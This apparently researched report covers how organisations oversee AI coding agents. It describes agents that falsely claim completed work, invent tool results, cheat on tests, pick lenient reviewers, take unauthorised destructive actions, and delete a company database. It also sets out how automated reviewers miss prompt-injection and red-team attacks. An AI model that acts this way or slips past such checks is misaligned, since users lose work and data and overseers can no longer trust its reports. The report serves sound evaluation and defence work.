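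Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should state whether an action can be undone, and that users should be able to refuse a whole approach, not just one command. One interviewee had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with his refusals.

To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. They also recommend against assigning approval to someone who benefits from saying yes. At the shop, an employee racing to launch a sale would not also decide whether the agent's changes to the payment code are safe.

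All of this takes time, and users may resist it. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A developer that adds such measures on its own could lose customers to one that doesn't, so the organisation deploying the agent will often have to require them and give employees time for them.

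## Can another AI model do the checking?

Developers have responded to approval fatigue by sending approval requests to an automated reviewer instead of a person. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, whose reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic published the design and first results in March 2026, and outside researchers have tested auto mode several times since. OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar reviewer for Codex, in April.

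### How auto mode decides

A proposed action can go through up to three stages.

1. The harness runs harmless tools, such as those that search files, without any review. It also applies the user's own rules, so a command that the user has banned goes no further.
2. A fast filter examines the remaining actions and answers only yes or no. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the same model examines it again more slowly, reasoning step by step before it decides.

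Anthropic measured what the slow stage adds. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions a check blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 invented attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

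The slow stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted that trade-off because a reviewer that blocks one in 12 harmless actions would bring back the interruptions it was meant to remove.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that a shared branch definitely belongs to the user. It also removes the results of tool calls, since these can contain prompt injections. If a web page tells the agent to send the shop's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't read the page, but it can still see that the user never asked for the passwords to be sent. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at judging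 overeager actions. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design leaves the reviewer without some of the facts it needs. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since had the harness supply a few facts directly, such as whether a code project is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

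According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, its reviewer works differently: it sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can look up missing information. It could therefore check who owns the job, but it also reads more text that an attacker or the agent may have written.

A separate check in Claude Code scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. An attack then has to get past this scan, mislead the agent, and produce an action the reviewer accepts.

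### What follows a refusal

The agent receives the reason for each refusal, so most false alarms lead to only one extra attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, approval prompts return until the user approves the action.

Unattended runs have no user to ask, so in March Anthropic ended such a run when it reached either limit. Under the rule in Anthropic's November documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. A few false alarms no longer ruin an overnight job, but an agent pursuing a harmful course gets more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of slipping through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 98 per cent (1 − 0.83 to the power of 20). Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. Removing the limit still takes away a protection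 against repeated attempts. OpenAI still interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

Users can overrule many of the reviewer's refusals by giving specific permission. Telling Claude Code "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is not enough to lift the block, but naming the branch as well can be. The permission normally covers one action. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so users who want to take them have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the reviewer fails to return a decision, the harness blocks the action.

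Auto mode encourages Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, which works against safety. Qu and colleagues found far fewer out-of-scope actions in the product that stopped to ask. When Claude doesn't ask, the reviewer has to catch misunderstandings that a question might have prevented.

### How much do the March results show?

The 0.4 per cent false alarm rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so it is fairly precise for that group. Employees of another company, with different systems and habits, may see more false alarms.

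The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 cases, about 9 of which were missed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. A reviewer might find those harder to spot too.

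In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user, for example, said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but every change did more harm than good.

The two rates are hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often dangerous actions occur. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The reviewer would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4 per cent), block about 8 of the dangerous ones and miss 2. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

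| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | False alarms | Correct blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

If 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, five out of six blocks are false alarms. Users who notice this may start to overrule every block, which would be a new form of approval fatigue. However, they would have only 48 blocks to review, instead of a prompt for most of the 10,000 actions. The damage comes from the dangerous actions that the checker misses, which number between 1 and 3 according to the confidence interval.

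Base rates also affect how to read reports from customers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal. One Gusto engineer found the refusals he received sensible, which is better evidence, though Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

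OpenAI's early figures look similar. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate them with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of these cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

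On invented test cases, Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal data. The 90.3 per cent figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which came from real cases. OpenAI measured the 99.1 per cent approval rate on requests that users had approved, so a refusal in that sample may be a false alarm or may have correctly stopped a dangerous action that the user had allowed.

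### The August evidence

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published several new comparisons. Only one, a comparison of flagged sessions, was based on real work. In that comparison, 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The gap persisted at every level of severity Anthropic examined.

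These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many it flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful sessions, the shares would be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent, even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if the systems also flagged sessions for an agent's blocked attempts.

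Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would raise the harm rate in manual sessions however well people reviewed commands. Some manual sessions may have included commands that nobody approved, because many users had written rules to skip prompts.

Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty. If the grader misses the same kinds of harmful action as the reviewer, auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence that the reviewer outperforms inattentive people, because both judged the same commands.

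Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the reviewer. Apollo spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again.

Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The result on unseen attacks matters most because it shows that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot to develop its methods. Neither miss rate applies to ordinary use, since the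 attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

### The prompt injection tests

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic in Claude Code and Codex. It tried each of 72 scenarios 10 times, making 720 attempts per model.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
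| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, leaving the reviewer and the scan very little to stop. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, even though Codex did worse overall.

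Even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could also be as high as about 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent. They were not, because each of the 72 scenarios appeared 10 times, and counting each scenario only once raises that upper limit to about 4 per cent.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test, but nobody had adapted them to the defences under test. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the result, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 per cent of the time. The comparison with Codex may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

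### Why did one test find an 81 per cent miss rate?

The first independent test produced a far worse result than Anthropic's own test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks in April. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart faulty services or remove stored files. For each task, they defined exactly which items the user had authorised the agent to change, and placed similar items nearby that it had to leave alone.

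The requests varied in how precisely they named their target, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. The clearest version of one request named the exact job to cancel, while the vaguest read only "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 per cent). The interval for Anthropic's result, 9 to 30 per cent, is far below this, so the small size of Anthropic's sample cannot explain the difference.

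Part of the gap is because the 81 per cent is calculated over all unauthorised actions, including some the reviewer never examined. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the reviewer still missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

Differences in the tasks explain much of the remaining gap between the two miss rates. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents from ordinary work, each conspicuous enough that somebody had noticed it. Ji and colleagues built tasks in which the right and wrong targets looked almost alike. For example, cancelling a job is a routine command that becomes dangerous only if the job belongs to a colleague. A reviewer that cannot see who owns each job has little basis for telling whether the command is safe. Ji and colleagues say that the two miss rates are not directly comparable and do not contradict each other.

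Higher stakes made the reviewer stricter but not much more accurate. When the tasks moved from test systems to important shared systems, the false alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent. Overall, the agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent without it.

The test used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each invented task only once. An AI model judged the actions, though it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions the researchers checked. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April. For these reasons, the 81 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate in normal use. The test still shows that auto mode is a weak safeguard when safety depends on exactly which of several similar items the user meant.

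### What a reviewer cannot see in a command

The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, because its effect depends on the files it uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary files, which removes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

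Wu and colleagues found that auto mode reduced harm slightly on two sets of tasks. On 682 tasks in which a careless agent could do harm, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7 per cent when no one checked the agent. On 102 harder tasks, in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed files, the figures were 62.7 and 71.6 per cent.

The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewer reads a short report of what changed, and Caper undoes the command if the reviewer rejects it. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, harm fell to 10.0 per cent on the first set and 6.9 per cent on the second. Caper blocked only 2.0 per cent of the tasks in a matching set where the same tools were harmless.

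Wu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their system was better, and they designed the harder set around the weakness it addresses. They also used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so their percentages do not describe Claude Code as Anthropic sells it. Caper cannot undo anything that has left the isolated copy, such as an email, and an attacker's program might behave well until it detects that the trial is over. The matched tasks are still convincing evidence that a reviewer judges better when it knows what a command does.

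Automated reviewers also depend heavily on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call in its tests that the user had told the agent to make. This is usually the right behaviour, because the user decides what to authorise. But it gives little protection to a user who has been tricked, like the Anthropic employee who passed on a colleague's malicious instructions in the February exercise.

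Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that their own testers misled it into approving some commands. They add that it does not protect against a model that hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

### From optional feature to default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of using Claude Code in about eight months.

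- In late March, Anthropic released it as a research preview, which Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists among that week's new features. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered it first to customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on themselves.
- In early June, Anthropic (2026) made it available on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, again as an option.
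- On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers on the Enterprise plan and those using the cloud platforms still had to choose it.
- By November, it was the default on every plan and cloud platform, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The current default applies when a person starts a session in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, using version 2.1.283 or later. It does not override a mode the user has already set, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions in organisations with Anthropic's set-up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode. In the latest versions, so do runs that a script starts without a person present. In those runs, the harness blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

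Whether the new default makes a user safer depends on what they did before. A quarter of sessions used to start with all permission checks off, and for those users, a reviewer that misses some dangerous actions is a clear improvement. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that let any program run without review. But someone who used to read every prompt carefully now relies on a reviewer that sometimes fails instead of their own judgement, and Anthropic conceded in March that this was arguably a step backwards.

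### Which actions should a person still review?

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and repeated this advice in the August announcement. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already do so. A cloud engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks each comment before the agent sends it to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages.

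An organisation can follow this advice by reserving human review for a few kinds of action. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands had answered a stream of mostly harmless prompts, so their results may not apply when prompts are rare. Claude Code lets users write rules that force an approval prompt for particular commands while auto mode handles the rest. The shop could require a prompt for every release to its live site, and the employee would then see a few a week instead of hundreds a day. Each prompt would still have to explain what the command will affect, or the employee would be as badly informed as the automated reviewer.

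A user can also state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked it", and the reviewer will block actions that break it. But the reviewer rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the harness summarises a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. At the shop, that means a rule against deploying in the agent's settings, and preferably an account without permission to deploy.

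## How can an organisation tell whether an agent's information and reports are true?

An automated reviewer can block a dangerous command, but it does not check the agent's closing message. When an agent reports that it has repaired the shop's discount codes, the employee needs answers to three questions, which together make up the agent's epistemic reliability:

- Are the facts the agent acted on true? It may have used an old price list.
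- Is its account of its own work accurate? It may report that every test passed without having run them.
- Does it know when it is unsure? It may state a guess about the fault as firmly as something it has checked.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can report unfinished work accurately or misdescribe what it did on a task it finished.

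### False facts

Agents often act on wrong assumptions about the systems they work in. *StateMirror* (2026) examines 4,398 runs by coding agents and finds at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9 per cent of them. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "tool hallucination" for inventing a tool, calling a real one with the wrong details or misrepresenting its output. It occurred in 46.6 per cent of failed runs and 32.3 per cent of successful ones, so a successful run doesn't show that the agent's information was correct throughout.

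Some agents invent an answer when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that they mostly did this after retrying once or not at all. The most harmful faults returned plausible but incomplete data. For example, if a shop's order system returns only 200 of last month's 1,350 orders without a warning, an agent may calculate the month's sales from those 200. DeepSeek invented answers least often of the models tested, but still did so in 27.2 per cent of runs with one kind of partial-data fault. When a system refused permission outright, agents rarely recovered but usually reported the failure honestly.

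An agent can also report the result of a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines faulty runs from 13 models and finds invented tool use in 0 to 42.5 per cent of them, depending on the model. The harness was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 faulty runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. Stopping the model's output at the tool request would remove this cause.

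An agent's answers can be unreliable even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions.

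Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they tested single answers, not agents. The scores therefore don't predict how often an agent will fail at ordinary work, but they do show that one successful trial is a poor basis for relying on an agent every day. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so organisations should give agents figures as text rather than screenshots where possible.

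### False reports

Yang and colleagues describe a user who asked a coding agent to repair a database that was missing some tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. It re-examined the code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code discarded every instruction for creating a table. The agent had changed the code, but its claim that the change worked was false.

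The researchers measured how common such claims are by comparing 435 work reports from a random sample of real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 33 to 42 per cent). In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69 per cent overstated the success of the task. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

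A false report can also hide work that the agent skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents running 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every model's context could hold all the files for a job at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model, but agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs.

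| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| It claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| It did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects that researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Failing to mention that a review was incomplete can mislead as much as a false claim. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 100 runs, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5, but it failed to mention that its review was incomplete in another 54, while Opus 5 never did this. A check that looked only for false statements would wrongly rank Grok-4.6 above Opus 5.

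An agent's claims of success need checking even on easy tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated personal apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8 per cent of failures came with a claim of success. This share was higher on easier tasks, because agents said they had finished after very little exploration.

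A report can mislead even when each sentence in it is true. Epoch AI, a research group, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

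Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's average score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused, but either way a person would have to check all of the research.

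### Misplaced confidence

An agent that can detect when its information may be wrong can warn the user or look for more. The newsletter Import AI describes a test of this ability. The agent uses a few experiments and a simulator to estimate how well a material conducts heat, and must give a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The researchers do not tell it that the simulator may be wrong, for example because it ignores heat escaping through the sides. An agent that relies too heavily on the simulator can give a narrow range that excludes the true value. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning setting to be reliable.

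IMDA suggests adding confidence scores to approval requests, and an organisation can check those scores against its own records. If an agent makes 200 claims with 90 per cent confidence, about 180 should be true. If only 150 are, reviewers should treat "90 per cent" from this agent as 75 per cent until its record improves. The organisation also needs to repeat this check for each kind of work, because an agent's confidence may be accurate when it writes code but not when it reads contracts. Similarly, pausing to ask the user for clarification helps only when the agent notices that it is unsure.

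### How errors build up over a long task

An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if its errors are independent and it never repairs them. If it notices and fully repairs half of them, lasting errors fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent of steps, and the chance of success rises to 61 per cent.

| Steps in the task | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
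|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

An agent that mistakes partial data for the full set has no reason to go back, so its later steps build on the error. On long tasks, noticing errors can therefore matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

Errors may also be correlated, meaning that one makes others more likely. Imagine an agent that misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but performs all other tasks perfectly. It is also right on 99 per cent of steps, yet it completes 99 per cent of its tasks. Its rare failures are harder to detect, though, because the wrong steps are consistent with each other, as with the agent that misreads the price list and then rewrites the tests to match.

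OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If errors were independent and equally likely in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 21 per cent for the longer tasks. The estimated rate is higher, perhaps because the agents repaired errors, or because some long tasks are easy throughout while agents fail at others from the start. An organisation should measure success on whole tasks of the length it plans to delegate, because it can't work out that rate from success on single steps.

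### What each check catches

No single check covers false facts, false reports and misplaced confidence. The table shows how the shop could use six of them.

| Practice | Example at the shop | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a system's state before changing it | The agent looks up whether customers still use a discount code before deleting it | Outdated or invented beliefs about the system | Changes that happen after the check |
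| Tie claims to sources | Each sales figure links to the orders behind it, with the date and the number of records | Unsupported claims and expired documents | A source that is itself wrong |
| Use tests the agent cannot alter | The IT department keeps some tests on a machine the agent cannot reach | Edited tests, and code written only to pass the visible ones | Requirements that no test covers |
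| Use a separate verifier | A colleague or another model compares the report with the records | Claims that the records contradict or do not support | Errors that the agent and the verifier share |
| Have the system keep the logs | The harness records each tool call and its output | Claims to have read a file or run a test that the agent never touched | A file that the agent read but misunderstood |
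| Audit at random | An employee redoes the checks on a random sample of finished jobs | Failures that nobody has complained about | Very rare failures |

Checks of a system's state work best when the harness or the receiving system enforces them, because an agent that is sure a server is idle may see no reason to check. The check should also come immediately before the change, since another person or agent may alter the system in between.

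Links to sources need to show whether the data is complete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tests a monitor that compares an agent's answers with the output of its tools. The monitor worked well when an invented claim conflicted with that output, but it missed most claims based on truncated data because they matched what the agent had received. If the shop's order system returned "200 of 1,350 records", a simple program could catch the mistake.

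Logs are the strongest evidence of what an agent did, as long as the agent cannot edit them. Smyth and colleagues showed that a file was unread by searching the transcript for its contents rather than relying on the agent's word. They also had to collect subagents' records separately, since each product stores these in its own way. An organisation that keeps only the main agent's log may be unable to check work the agent delegated. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

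### When agents learn to pass the test

Tests lose much of their value as evidence if agents can pass them without doing the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how this behaviour spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore make the faulty test pass only by cheating.

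When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When applied to a cheat, the label was in effect a false report of success, and other agents relied on it.

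Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

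The evidence is mixed on whether cheating persists from one problem to the next. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

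Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results therefore don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in real teams of agents, but they support Vaid's advice to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An organisation might also remove rejected cheats from records that other agents read, although nobody has tested whether this stops the spread.

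### Why a second model may repeat the first one's errors

A second model used as a verifier may not provide an independent check, because the two models may have learned from similar data and have difficulty with the same things. Suppose an agent makes false claims in 10 of 100 reports, and the verifier usually misses 20 per cent of false claims. If its misses are independent of the agent's errors, it misses two of the false reports. If neither model can recognise the error in five of the 10, the verifier misses all five, plus one of the other five at its usual rate, for a total of six.

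Tests show that different models share many errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs. If each model had failed half the questions independently, all eight would have failed only about 11 questions in common in a single run. These results predate GPT-6 Astra's addition to the test. On text, *BrainBench* (2026) finds that eight Claude and GPT models never correctly answered three of 100 common-sense questions. Two models that agree may therefore both be wrong, particularly when counting objects in an image, where all eight models in *HumanSightBench* failed 62 per cent of the counting questions.

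A verifier can also make the same mistakes as a person. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that AI judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Zhu and Cai argue that a verifier should compare the system's actual state with the goal, rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. At the shop, the verifier would enter a discount code and check the price.

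Giving the verifier a method also helps. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report and compare it with the work records. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it had the same records but was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers based the detector's guidance on their own list of common errors and scored the detector against their own judgements, so it may do less well elsewhere.

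The agent should not choose its own verifier. In one experiment, agents doing AI research could send their drafts to several AI reviewing tools. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. Other reviews had found many of the faults that human experts later raised. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the research team, says that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. A verifier therefore needs the power to hold back the work until somebody has dealt with its objections.

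### How much can an audit prove?

Complaints are a poor measure of how often reports are false, because users complain only about errors they notice. Auditing a random sample of the agent's jobs can find the others. Someone other than the agent should choose the sample, and the agent should not know which jobs are in it.

A small audit is enough to find a common problem. If 37 per cent of reports contain a false claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, an audit of 10 reports has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. If the shop audits 300 random jobs and finds no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding no failures in 300 jobs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. An agent that handles 10,000 jobs a month could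 therefore still fail at about 100 of them.

Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives roughly the highest failure rate consistent with them, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean cases. This assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed only 39 per cent of silent faults. If auditors catch the same share of failures, 300 clean cases are compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.6 per cent. Auditors should therefore work from the logs and the system itself, not from the agent's summary. The shop could also check every job that involves refunds or customer data, and estimate the failure rate for the rest from the random sample.

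### Asking an agent why it made a mistake

After a failure, people often ask the agent for an explanation. The agent generates its answer from the conversation so far, including the user's complaint. It may correctly point out a line in the log, but it has no reliable record of how it chose its actions. Its explanation can therefore be plausible, apologetic and wrong, as can the "confession" that an agent wrote at PocketOS after deleting the company's database.

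An agent's admissions of error need checking as well, because it may give in to a confident user even when its original claim was right. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 56 of these cases, the work records were not enough to determine what had happened.

A better way to find a cause is to change one thing and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as Vaid did. Agents that copied a cheat often wrote that the team's record had approved it, but a model's written reasoning can omit what actually influenced it. Vaid therefore showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. They copied it less often when the label no longer said "accepted". An organisation can similarly replay a failed task many times in a test copy of its system, changing one feature at a time. If the shop's agent says it deleted a discount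 code because an instruction was ambiguous, the IT department can reword the instruction and see whether the deletions stop.

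## What do known failures of deployed agents show?

The deletion at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 is unusually well documented. Both the company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, described it in detail, whereas most public accounts of an agent's failure come from one side. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway and used Cursor's coding agent with the model Claude Opus 4.6.

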